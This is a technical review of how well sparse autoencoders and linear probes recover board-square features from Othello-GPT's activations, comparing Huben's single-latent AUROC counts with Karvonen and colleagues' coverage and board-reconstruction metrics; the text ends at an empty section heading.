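# Recovery of board-state features by sparse autoencoders in Othello-GPT

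## Othello-GPT, its board representation and sparse autoencoders

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that predicts the next move in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, with no board, colours or rules. Researchers can nevertheless read the contents of nearly every square from its internal activations, using simple classifiers trained on labelled positions. This makes the model a convenient test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break activations into parts without using labels. Nobody has a list of the parts a good SAE should find in a language model, but the contents of the 64 squares are a strong candidate for such a list in Othello-GPT. How much of this list SAEs recover has been disputed since 2024, when Robert Huben and colleagues reported finding only 9 of 180 board features. Later studies,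 which used other SAEs and other ways of counting, recovered most of the board.

### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc has a black side and a white side, and the side facing up shows who owns it. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight row of the opponent's discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between it and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover then flips the discs in every such row. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must make a legal move if one exists and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, sometimes with squares still empty.

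In the federation's sample opening, White starts with discs on D4 and E5, and Black with discs on E4 and D5. Black can play C4, D3, E6 or F5, and chooses C4. The white disc on D4 now lies between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White can answer at C3, E3 or C5, and chooses C3. D4 now lies on the diagonal between white discs on C3 and E5, so it turns white again. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, though neither player has moved there. The move list "C4, C3" determines the whole board, but finding the colour of each disc requires working out the flips.

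Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a transformer has to compute the board at every point in the game in parallel, in a fixed number of layers. It has no loop for updating a stored board after every move, which is how a programmer would track the game.

### The model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built Othello-GPT to test whether a sequence predictor learns only surface correlations or also forms some model of the process that generates the sequence. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and a 512-dimensional residual stream, which is the vector at each move position that every layer reads from and adds to. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, give its size as 25.3 million parameters. The vocabulary has 60 move tokens, one for each square except the four centre squares,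 which start full. The training set was 20 million games of random legal play, so the model learned which moves are legal but not which are good. Forfeited turns are not recorded in the move sequence, so when one player forfeits, the other colour moves twice in a row.

The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time on games outside the training set, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Li and colleagues also retrained the network without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the performance. Forfeits are a harder test, because a model that simply alternated colours would get them wrong. Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that predictions were legal at 99.94% of positions overall and at 98.67% of positions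 after a forfeit.

Li and colleagues trained a second version of the model on 80% of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and it predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Most later work uses the version they trained on random games and released, though a few researchers trained their own copies of the same design.

Li and colleagues number Othello-GPT's layers from 1, while Cao and colleagues number them from 0. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on the residual stream "after the sixth layer". Cao and colleagues reused five of those SAEs and call the same location "layer 5". The layer numbers below run from 0 to 7, so layer 5 means the residual stream after the sixth layer.

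### Reading the board from activations

To look for a board inside the network, Li and colleagues trained probes. A probe is a separate classifier that takes the residual stream at one move position and guesses what a given square holds; the true board supplies the labels during training. A linear probe for square $s$ computes three scores,

$$\ell_s = W_s h,$$

where $h$ is the activation, a list of 512 numbers, and $W_s$ is a 3×512 matrix. The highest score gives the guess. Each row of $W_s$ is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation points along it. A nonlinear probe puts a small hidden layer in between and can therefore compute combinations of its inputs.

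Linear probes trained to label each square black, white or empty never got below 20% error, not much better than the roughly 27% they reached on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which add a hidden layer, reached 1.7%. The hidden layer barely reduced the error on the random network, so the stronger probe alone does not explain the gain. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

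Garg later showed that even the linear score can be reached without any knowledge of flips. Garg trained a classifier that receives only which squares the players have placed discs on, who placed them and how long ago. It never computes a flip, but it reached an accuracy of about 0.80, compared with 0.745 for Garg's own linear black/white probe.

After noticing neurons that fired on every other move, Nanda tried labelling each disc by its relation to the player to move, with "mine" for that player's own discs and "theirs" for the opponent's. Linear probes worked almost perfectly with these new labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) expanded this into a full study in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) compared the new labels with the earlier ones on a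 copy of the model that they trained themselves. This table compares their linear results with the nonlinear results of Li and colleagues, as accuracy in per cent.

| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| 1 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 75.7 | 95.2 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
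| 5 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| 6 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 |

The labels matter because the model predicts the moves of both sides. Let $m = +1$ if a disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t = +1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc is black exactly when $mt$ is positive. Suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ along two directions. A linear probe can then only compute a weighted sum $am + bt + c$, which cannot match the sign of $mt$ in all four cases. For black discs, the sum must be positive at both $m = t = +1$ and $m = t = -1$, and adding these two conditions gives $c > 0$. For white discs, the sum must be negative in both cases, which gives $c < 0$, a contradiction. A probe with a hidden layer can match the sign of $mt$, and Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes had read off whose turn it was and who owned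 the disc, then combined the two.

There is decent evidence for that account. Nanda trained a linear probe on Black's turns only, where $t$ never varies, and it was nearly perfect. It also transferred fairly well to White's turns once Nanda swapped its outputs. The account also requires the model to represent whose turn it is. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin found that a linear probe on a separately trained copy of the model could identify this more than 99% of the time.

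Relative labels are the natural choice for predicting legal moves, as Hazineh and colleagues argue, because the flanking rule refers only to one's own discs and the opponent's. One set of computations then serves both colours. A disc's relative label depends on whose turn it is as well as on its colour. In the sample opening, the black disc on E4 never flips, but it is mine at the start, theirs after C4 and mine again after C3. The disc on D4 flips twice and is theirs throughout. Because players sometimes forfeit a turn, mine and theirs do not strictly follow odd and even moves, so Baldwin and Cao and colleagues both took the player to move from the actual course of the game.

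Recent linear-probe accuracies agree with the early ones. Cao and colleagues measured 0.9940, 0.9948 and 0.9943 at layers 5, 6 and 7 on 1,000 held-out games. Garg, with far fewer training positions, got 0.986, which closes 92% of the gap between the flip-free classifier and a perfect score. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new models on variants of Othello and found that linear mine/theirs/empty probes work there too, though somewhat less well in early layers and in models trained on a mixture of games.

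### Editing the board

A probe can decode information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues tested whether editing the board representation changed the model's predictions. They used gradient descent to adjust the residual stream until the nonlinear probe's output was a board with one square changed, and repeated this at each later layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The average number of errors per case was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

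Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with one addition per layer,

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p,$$

where $p$ is the linear probe's direction for the desired content and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Flipping a disc this way cut the average error from 2.723 to 0.10, and erasing one cut it from 2.73 to 0.02. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, changed several squares at once and still had almost no errors. They searched for the best strengths case by case, which flatters the number somewhat.

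Baldwin's most drastic edit replaced the whole residual stream at a middle layer with a vector, computed backwards from the probe, that encoded the board of a different game. The model's predictions then largely matched that board. Since the vector contained only what the board probe can express, the later layers evidently need little else to separate legal moves from illegal ones.

Hazineh and colleagues made these edits one layer at a time. The edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probes are close to their most accurate. In a one-layer model, a linear probe could read the board, but editing the board representation did nothing. So high probe accuracy at a layer does not show that the model still uses the board there. This matters when choosing where to place an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs at layer 5, the last layer before the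 edits stop working.

The model probably doesn't rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspected that the model uses simpler shortcuts when the board is nearly full. Editing the board representation still worked in that phase, cutting the average error from 1.988 to 0.112.

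### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE receives the same activations as a probe but no labels. Its task is to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a large set that it learns during training. That set is its dictionary. In the standard form that Karvonen and colleagues use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of non-negative numbers $f$, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

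$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. Each entry of $f$ is one latent's activation on this input, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that latent's direction. Dictionaries usually have many more latents than the activation vector has dimensions. For example, the SAEs that Cao and colleagues compare have 8,192 latents for 512 dimensions.

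Training minimises, on average over many activations,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Without the penalty, a dictionary with sixteen times more directions than dimensions could reconstruct any activation in infinitely many ways, with thousands of latents slightly active and none of them meaningful. The penalty favors reconstructions with little total activation. The hope is that the few directions that keep recurring are the ones the network itself uses, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. The columns of $W_d$ must have length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction.

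Ideally, the loss would penalise $L_0$, the number of active latents. But $L_0$ changes in discrete steps and provides no useful gradient, so the loss uses the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the activations, instead. The $L_1$ penalty is known to cause shrinkage, which means it pushes activations that should be large below the values that would give the best reconstruction. Several newer SAE designs try to fix this.

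### The 192 properties

Each of the 64 squares has three possible contents, which gives 64 × 3 = 192 yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "D4 is theirs". The linear probes have one direction for each property. Four of the properties are never true, because the centre squares start full and no disc leaves the board. Some studies count fewer properties. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, leave out the 64 "empty" properties and score the other 128. The properties also overlap because each square has exactly one content at a time, so two directions per square are enough to tell the three contents apart. By Nanda's count, these directions take up 128 of the 512 dimensions.

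Karvonen and colleagues turned to board games because research on language models had no list of true features to check an SAE against. In Othello, a program can replay the moves and compute the true value of all 192 properties at every position. The probes recover these properties with more than 99% accuracy from the same vectors that the SAE takes as input, and the edits show that the model uses those directions. So if an SAE has no latent for a square, the reason is not that its input lacks the information.

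The probes do not show whether the model stores the board as 192 separate units, because a linear probe succeeds whenever some weighted sum of the activation gives the answer. Baldwin encountered this problem when an edit meant to flip the disc on A1 also flipped B2 in the model's representation, because the two probe directions are not at right angles. Baldwin could not tell whether the model entangles the two squares or the probe had picked up a correlation between them in the data.

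Lee and colleagues give a more systematic reason for caution. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each content, and scores every pairing as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c ,$$

where the matrix $B$ is a linear function of the activation. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per content it reaches 99% accuracy, using 56,582 parameters against 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Ordinary low-rank compression of the linear probes to the same size gets only 85%, so the squares and contents share more structure than a generic compression can exploit. The geometry of the board shows up as well: about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belong to squares that touch it on the board. Lee and colleagues expressly do not claim that Othello-GPT stores the board in this factored form. Their result shows that the same 192 read-outs fit a quite different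 description.

It is therefore reasonable to look for one latent per property in an SAE, but the training objective does not require it. Such a dictionary would have 64 latents active at every position, one for each square, and the sparsity penalty favours a latent that covers several squares if the combination is common enough. The network already contains units of that kind. Nanda describes a neuron in layer 5 that appears to respond when one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal is theirs and the one after that is mine, which makes the empty square a legal move. A latent for the same pattern would correspond to something the model computes but would score poorly as a detector for any one of the three squares.

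## Testing latents one at a time against single squares

The most direct way to compare an SAE with the board is to pick one property, such as "D3 is empty", and search the dictionary for a single latent that tracks it. Robert Huben and colleagues got their count of 9 out of 180 this way in March 2024. Huben later raised the count to 33 by moving to earlier layers and changing the SAE. Both counts depend heavily on how the test scores a latent.

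### Scoring a latent as a classifier

A latent's activation can serve as a score for any yes-or-no property. The researcher records the activation at many positions and replays the games to find where the property is true. AUROC is the chance that a random position where the property is true has a higher activation than a random position where it is false, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the activation separates the two groups perfectly. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold above which the latent counts as "on". Cao and colleagues point out this advantage when they use AUROC to score a detector of illegal moves. Huben's dictionary had 1,024 latents, so testing each one against all 192 properties meant computing nearly 200,000 scores.

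The score drops quickly when a latent misses cases. Suppose a latent fires at a share $r$ of the positions where the property is true and at a share $q$ of the positions where it is false, always with the same strength. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + r - q}{2}.$$

A latent that never fires wrongly scores 0.75 if it fires on only half of the true cases, and 0.9 if it fires on 80% of them.

A dictionary might have one latent that fires when D4 and E4 are both mine, and another that fires when D4 is mine and E4 is theirs. Together they identify exactly the positions where D4 is mine. But if the two situations are equally common, each latent scores only 0.75 for "D4 is mine", and a search for latents above 0.9 finds neither. So the test can show whether a dictionary has a dedicated latent for a square, but not that it has lost the information about that square, because several latents may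 carry it jointly. Cao and colleagues make the same point about two newer measures, which they warn are easily confused. One scores the best single latent for each property, and the other uses all the latents together to reconstruct the board.

High scores need some care too, especially for "empty". Squares fill up during the game and never become empty again, so a latent that tracked only the move number would already be a fair detector of empty squares. Let $t$ be the fraction of the game played, and suppose a square is equally likely to fill at any time. The positions where it is empty then have density $2(1-t)$, and the positions where it is full have density $2t$. The chance that a random empty position comes earlier than a random full one is

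$$\int_0^1 2t\,(2t - t^2)\,dt = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

The number can be even higher for squares that usually fill early. A score of 0.8 for "empty" is therefore no evidence that a latent is related to the square.

Huben counted a latent as a good classifier if its AUROC was above 0.9. Huben called this cutoff "semi-arbitrary" and chose it because nearly all the linear probes passed it. A latent that passes may still be wrong quite often. For example, a latent that fires at 90% of the positions where a property is true and 10% of those where it is false has an AUROC of exactly 0.9. If the property is true at one position in ten, half of that latent's firings are wrong.

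### Huben's experiment

Huben trained a new Othello-GPT with the same number of layers and the same residual stream width as Li and colleagues' model, but on far less data (640,000 games, each seen twice). The new model made illegal predictions about 5% of the time, far more often than the original.

To check that this weaker model still represented the board, Huben trained linear probes with the labels mine, theirs and empty on the residual stream at layer 6, leaving out the first and last few moves of each game. (Layer numbers in this section are each study's own, and may differ by one from a count that starts at 0.) The probes were wrong about 10% of the time, so the board could still be read from Huben's model, though less accurately than from better-trained versions.

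To compare probes with latents, Huben needed one score per property. A probe gives three scores for a square, one for each possible content. Adding the same amount to all three leaves the prediction unchanged, so only the differences between them matter. Huben therefore scored each content by

$$a - \tfrac{1}{2}(b + c),$$

where $a$ is the probe's score for that content and $b$ and $c$ are its scores for the other two. By this measure, 180 of the 192 probe directions had an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 all belong to the four centre squares. This is where the 180 in the headline result comes from: it is the number of properties that a linear direction could detect, at the chosen standard, in the activations that the SAE received.

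The SAE had 1,024 latents, twice the width of the residual stream, and Huben trained it on four passes through the activations from 100,000 games. Its encoder and decoder used the same directions (tied weights), and its decoder had no constant offset. On average 12% of the latents were active, or about 122 at each position, and the reconstruction left 17% of the variance unexplained. Huben, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Robert_AIZI, defended this density in the discussion of the study. A dictionary with one latent per property needs only 64 active latents, so the density did not rule out such a dictionary.

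Nine latents scored above 0.9, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. Huben looked at boards for one of them, latent 395, and confirmed that it distinguished an empty square next to the centre from a filled one. The best latent for the owner of a disc scored 0.86, on a corner square, and the best away from the corners scored 0.828. The probes had passed 0.9 for both "mine" and "theirs" on all 60 squares outside the centre, but no latent in this dictionary passed 0.9 for either on any of those squares.

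The latents that Huben found covered only features that can be computed without tracking flips, which Huben noted were the easy cases. The model can determine whether D3 is empty by checking whether D3 appears in the move list. The owner of a corner disc is almost as simple to work out, because corner discs never flip. Apart from forfeits, the owner depends only on whether the disc was placed an odd or an even number of turns ago.

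### Random seeds and probe directions

A single training run could miss squares by bad luck, so Huben trained the SAE ten times on the same data, with different initial weights and a different data order. Latents for the 12 squares around the centre appeared repeatedly, as did latents for the corners, which were the only squares with latents above 0.9 for "mine" or "theirs". The corner latent in the main run had scored 0.86, so small differences between runs can move a latent across the 0.9 threshold and change the count. No run produced a latent for any of the four centre squares, but the probes also did poorly there.

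The same squares recurred across seeds, so the pattern probably comes from the model or the games rather than chance in one run. Huben suggested that the inner squares stand out because players can move there from the start and because those moves affect which later moves are legal, but did not test this. Part of the effect may also come from the scoring. Inner squares tend to fill early, which is when a latent that tracks the move number looks most like an empty-square detector. A comparison with the move number alone would help separate the two explanations. It would not affect the corner latents for "mine" and "theirs", since ownership changes sides with every turn.

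For each of the 192 probe directions, Huben also found the latent with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. The best matches were around 0.6, well above chance. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.035 in absolute value, according to Cao and colleagues, and even the best of 1,024 random directions would reach only about 0.14. Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because any dictionary trained on these activations will favour the directions in which they vary most.

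The directions can match this well even though few latents work as classifiers, because a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the probe also has a component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$ at right angles to it. The latent will be an excellent detector of the square if the activations barely vary along that second component, but it will mostly follow something else if they vary a lot. Huben argued that a cosine of 0.6 is enough for a nearly perfect classifier, which is true in the first case, but the low AUROC scores suggest that the second case is more common. Several latents with high cosines and poor scores followed other clear patterns, such as a line of five discs of one colour.

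### Earlier layers and untied weights

After readers questioned the choice of layer and the tied weights, Huben changed both. Layers 2 and 3 worked best, with up to 30 latents above 0.9 at layer 3. These latents covered squares next to the centre and on the edge of the board. Only one latent corresponded to a square in the ring of 20 squares in between.

The count fits the editing results of Hazineh and colleagues, whose edits also worked best in the middle layers. Probes, by contrast, become more accurate in later layers. Latents for single squares may be easiest to find where the model still uses the squares to work out its prediction. The parallel with the editing results is loose, since the two studies used different models.

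Tied weights limit an SAE because detecting a property and reconstructing it can require different directions. For example, Baldwin found that the probe directions for A1 and B2 overlap. A latent that responds to A1 alone needs an encoder direction that cancels the influence of B2, but to rebuild the activation, the decoder should add the direction the model uses for A1, including the overlap. An SAE with tied weights has to use one direction for both. Untying the weights gave a small improvement, mainly in layers 2 to 4, and Huben revised the headline result from 9 to 33 of 180. Most of the ring between the centre and the edge was still missing.

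The revised fraction is slightly too high. Andrew Quaisley (2024), in *Research Report: Alternative sparsity methods for sparse autoencoders with OthelloGPT*, notes that Huben counted latents rather than properties, so a property detected by two latents counts twice. Quaisley reran the standard SAE at layer 3 with Huben's model and code, using untied weights, and found latents for 29 different properties. Huben's counting method would have given 35, close to Huben's 33. It is therefore fairer to say that, with the improved SAE, about 16% of the 180 properties had at least one good latent.

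Quaisley also trained an SAE without a sparsity penalty, and it had a good latent for only one property. So the penalty pushes the dictionary towards latents for single squares, though most squares still get none. The counts in the table all come from Huben's weaker model.

| SAE | Layer | Weights | Latents or properties above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huben, original | 6 | tied | 9 latents |
| Huben, earlier layers | 3 | tied | up to 30 latents |
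| Huben, revised | middle layers | untied | 33 latents |
| Quaisley, standard penalty | 3 | untied | 29 properties (35 latents) |
| Quaisley, no penalty | 3 | untied | 1 property |

The SAE was also fairly rough, so a low count from it is weak evidence about what a better one could do. Its training used about 21 million activations, many of them repeats, from four passes over 52 positions in each of 100,000 games. A commenter on the study thought the SAE was seriously undertrained and suggested 10 or 100 times as much data. Cao and colleagues trained their 2026 SAEs on 300 million activations. Huben had also not checked how well Othello-GPT predicts moves when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, so it is hard to know how much the missing 17% of the variance matters.

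### Repeating the test on the original model

The most obvious objection to the result is that the SAE may have failed to find clean features for the squares because Huben's copy of Othello-GPT had never learned the board state properly. The model made an illegal prediction one time in twenty, and its probes were wrong one time in ten.

Huben thought features in a better model should be less ambiguous and therefore easier to find. But the probes had found the board in the weaker model, and Huben saw it as a real limitation if SAEs could not do the same. Huben also wondered whether, if SAEs work only on very well-trained models, large language models would be trained well enough.

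A replication soon made the objection less convincing. Andy Arditi and colleagues in Nanda's stream of the MATS research programme had already trained SAEs on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' original model, using several dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. Arditi reported in the discussion of Huben's study that the results were "extremely similar". The group gave no counts, so we can't tell how close the agreement was. But the original model almost never predicts an illegal move, and the board state can be read from it almost perfectly, so poor training of Huben's model is unlikely to be the main reason for the low count at that layer.

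The replication provides no evidence about the earlier layers, where Huben later found most of the latents. Another commenter had looked at these layers in the original model, mostly using SAEs with 512 to 1,024 latents. Latents for mine, theirs or empty were rare in the later layers and more common in the middle ones, where they also included squares outside the inner ring. This report is also informal and gives no numbers, but it agrees with Huben's layer-by-layer results and suggests that the first count would have looked better in an earlier layer than layer 6.

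### Other tests of single latents

Before Huben, Girit and Rezaei (2023) tried to interpret SAE latents in Othello-GPT in a student project at MIT, *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*. They trained SAEs on the original model of Li and colleagues, then looked at the boards that activated randomly chosen latents most strongly, rather than testing latents against the contents of squares. They could make no sense of many of these latents.

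Their SAEs also reconstructed Othello-GPT's activations less accurately than similar SAEs reconstructed those of Pythia-70m, a small language model. With 8,192 latents, the mean squared error ranged from 0.370 to 0.833 over the first five layers of Othello-GPT, against 0.056 to 0.148 for Pythia. They took this as a sign that SAEs struggle with tasks that require multi-step reasoning. The comparison is hard to interpret because the raw error also depends on how large each model's activations are.

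Two of Girit and Rezaei's tests did concern places on the board. They first suspected that some latents at layer 4 respond to the location of the last move. For each latent, they grouped the last moves at which it fired into areas of 3×3 squares, and found that most latents fired for moves all over the board. When they did the same with the next move, they found that a hundred or more latents fired mainly when that move fell in one or two areas. For one latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents, the next move was in the area around G4 at 90% of the positions where the latent fired.

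If these games were random play, like the model's training games, no latent could predict which legal move would come next. A latent could reach 90% only by firing when most of the legal moves lay in that area. The result is therefore about where a player can move, and gives little information about what the squares hold.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) later used the same kind of score as Huben, with a lower threshold. Du and colleagues trained their own Othello-GPT, and SAEs at each of its eight layers with ten random seeds. For each seed, they took the top 50 latents with an AUROC above 0.7 for the contents of a square and counted how often each square appeared. Corners and edges stood out in the first layer, and central squares became prominent in layers 2 and 4. They concluded that the model first captures the shape of the board and then the changing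 centre. But a latent that tracks only the move number can score about 0.83 for an empty square, so a threshold of 0.7 admits latents with no special connection to the square. The counts are therefore better evidence of differences between layers than of latents for single squares.

The same study has a more informative result on corners, although it was looking for latents that detect stable discs, which can't be flipped for the rest of the game. Under the rule that Du and colleagues used, a corner disc is stable as soon as a player places it, so detecting a stable corner is the same as detecting a filled one. At layer 2, two latents reached 0.950 and 0.948 for two different corners, which agrees with Huben's finding that corners are among the easiest squares to recover.

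For these latents, counting every match above a cut can also count the same latent several times. Du and colleagues treated an occupied edge square as stable if it was next to a stable square, so stability spreads outwards from the corners. The latent that scored 0.948 for its corner also scored 0.907 for the next square along the edge, and 0.891, 0.877, 0.864 and 0.851 for the next four. A latent that detects only the corner would produce this steady decline, because the filled corner makes the neighbouring squares stable. Du and colleagues used a cut of 0.8 for stability, so this one latent counts as a match for six squares in a row.

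## Rebuilding the whole board from many latents

Several latents can identify a square together even if none tracks it alone. Karvonen and colleagues measured this in 2024 by pooling what all the active latents imply about the board. Their best score for rebuilding the board on Li and colleagues' original model was 0.95 out of 1, close to the 0.99 of linear probes. When they scored only the best single latent for each property, the best average was 0.52, though this is probably too low because of a quirk in how their code calculates the average.

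Karvonen explains the reasoning in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post about the study. Karvonen's group required only that a latent be right when it was on. Unlike Huben, they did not require it to catch most of the true cases. Part of the motivation came from studies of chess experts, who remember realistic positions well but randomly placed pieces badly. This suggests that experts store patterns rather than single squares, and a network might do the same. A latent for a pattern of several discs would reliably indicate each disc in the pattern, but it would miss most of the positions where any one of those discs is present.

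### Turning latents into detectors

Both scores treat a latent as a detector that is either on or off. Let $f_i(x)$ be the activation of latent $i$ on input $x$, and let $f_i^{\max}$ be the highest activation of that latent, which Karvonen's group estimated from 256,000 tokens (one token is one move in Othello). For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, the detector is

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t\, f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

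At $t = 0$, the detector is on whenever the latent is active. The group tried ten thresholds, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

Raising the threshold usually makes a detector more reliable, but it also makes the detector fire less often. The blog post gives an example from a chess model studied alongside Othello-GPT. When latent 172 was active at all, there was a white knight on F3 98% of the time and a black bishop on G4 79% of the time. When its activation was above half of its maximum, the bishop was there 98% of the time. So the latent reliably indicates the knight at the low threshold and both pieces at the higher one.

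For Othello, Karvonen and colleagues scored only the 128 "mine" and "theirs" properties. Leaving out "empty" makes the test harder in one respect, because Huben's first nine latents all detected empty squares and would have contributed little or nothing to the score.

They also used only positions where White is about to move. This avoids complications from labels that change sides every turn, but "mine" then always refers to White, so the scores can't distinguish a latent for "D4 is mine" from one for "D4 is white". The latents are probably of the first kind, since Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents typically follow the player to move, as the linear probes do.

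### Coverage

Coverage measures how well single latents match single properties. For each property, it takes the detector with the highest F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the detector's firings that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true cases that it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

F1 is high only if both are high. Coverage is the average of these best scores over the set of properties $G$:

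$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

A dictionary gets a coverage of 1 only if it has a perfect latent for every property. Unlike Huben's count, coverage has no cutoff, so a latent that would narrowly miss one still contributes almost as much as a latent that would just meet it.

The formula allows a different threshold for each property, but the accompanying text describes trying each threshold and keeping the best coverage score, which suggests one threshold for the whole dictionary. Cao and colleagues use a single threshold when they run the same evaluation code. Choosing a threshold for each property cannot lower the score and may raise it, but probably only slightly, because the best threshold was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

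It is not obvious what coverage a good SAE should have. Karvonen points out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* that an SAE could represent the model's activations faithfully and still score well below 1 if the model itself works with combinations of squares.

### Board reconstruction

Board reconstruction pools the latents in three steps, starting with labeling them. Karvonen's group ran the SAE on 1,000 games and gave latent $i$ the label $g$ if the property $g$ was true in at least 95% of the positions where the latent's detector was on, with no requirement on recall. A latent could get no labels, one label or several. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a chess latent that indicates both a black queen on D5 and a white pawn on D4.

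The next step is to predict the board in 1,000 other games. The prediction for a property is

$$\hat{g}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for any latent } i \text{ with the label } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Finally, the group compared the 128 predictions at each position with the true board, computed one F1 score per position, and averaged the scores. They repeated this for each threshold and reported the best result. Empty squares affect the score only by lowering it when a latent wrongly indicates a disc on one.

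The rule is deliberately simple, with no weights or majority vote. One wrong latent is therefore enough to put a disc on the wrong square, and the rule can even predict that a square is both mine and theirs. Errors can also accumulate. Suppose two latents carry the label "D4 is mine", and each is on in 10% of positions with a precision of 0.95. If they are right in the same positions but wrong in different ones, at least one is on in 10.5% of positions, and predicting "mine" whenever either is on has a precision of 9.5/10.5, or about 0.90.

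Karvonen and colleagues chose this rule because a person can follow it, and they warn that other rules might give qualitatively different results. A classifier that weighed the latents against each other might recover more of the board from the same dictionary, so the score may understate how much information about the board the latents contain.

The labels come from the true board, so the procedure uses supervision, but only after the SAE has finished training. Testing on new games matters because, with 8,192 latents and 128 properties, the search covers over a million possible labels. Cao and colleagues report that a latent must be on in at least ten positions to receive a label. If a property were true 40% of the time, a latent that was on at only ten unrelated positions would get that label by luck about once in 10,000 tries. If every pair had the same chance, the search would produce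 about a hundred false labels. On new games, such labels produce errors and lower the score.

Cao and colleagues also describe a slightly different final step, which pools the predictions for all squares and positions into one F1 score. Pooling gives more weight to late positions, which have more discs, whereas an average over boards counts each position equally. The two studies therefore report similar but not identical measures.

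### Why the two scores can differ so much

Suppose D4 is mine in 40% of positions. A latent is on in 10% of all positions, and D4 is mine in 97% of those. Its precision is 0.97, but it catches only 9.7 of every 40 true cases, so its recall is 0.24. Its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.97 \times 0.24}{0.97 + 0.24} \approx 0.39.$$

Suppose the dictionary has four latents like this, and no two are on at once. Together they are on in 40% of all positions and right in 38.8% of all positions, which gives a precision, recall and F1 of 0.97. If every property had four such latents, the reconstruction score would be about 0.97, while the best single latent for each property would score only 0.39.

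These latents would also fail Huben's test. Each is on in 24% of the true cases and 0.5% of the false ones, so its AUROC is about 0.62, far below the cutoff of 0.9.

Coverage has an odd property in this example. A latent that is on at every position has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.57. It carries no information about D4, yet it beats the latent with 97% precision. In general, a latent that is always on scores

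$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

for a property that is true in a share $p$ of positions. Its AUROC is only 0.5, which correctly marks it as useless. So coverage needs a baseline before anyone can interpret it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether SAE latents in a chess model detect that the player to move can give check. The best latent had an F1 of 0.54, but an SAE trained on a chess model with random weights reached 0.52. Board reconstruction separated the trained and random models much more clearly, scoring 0.27 and 0.03 respectively, because a latent that is nearly always on can't reach 95% precision for a property like this.

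### The Othello results

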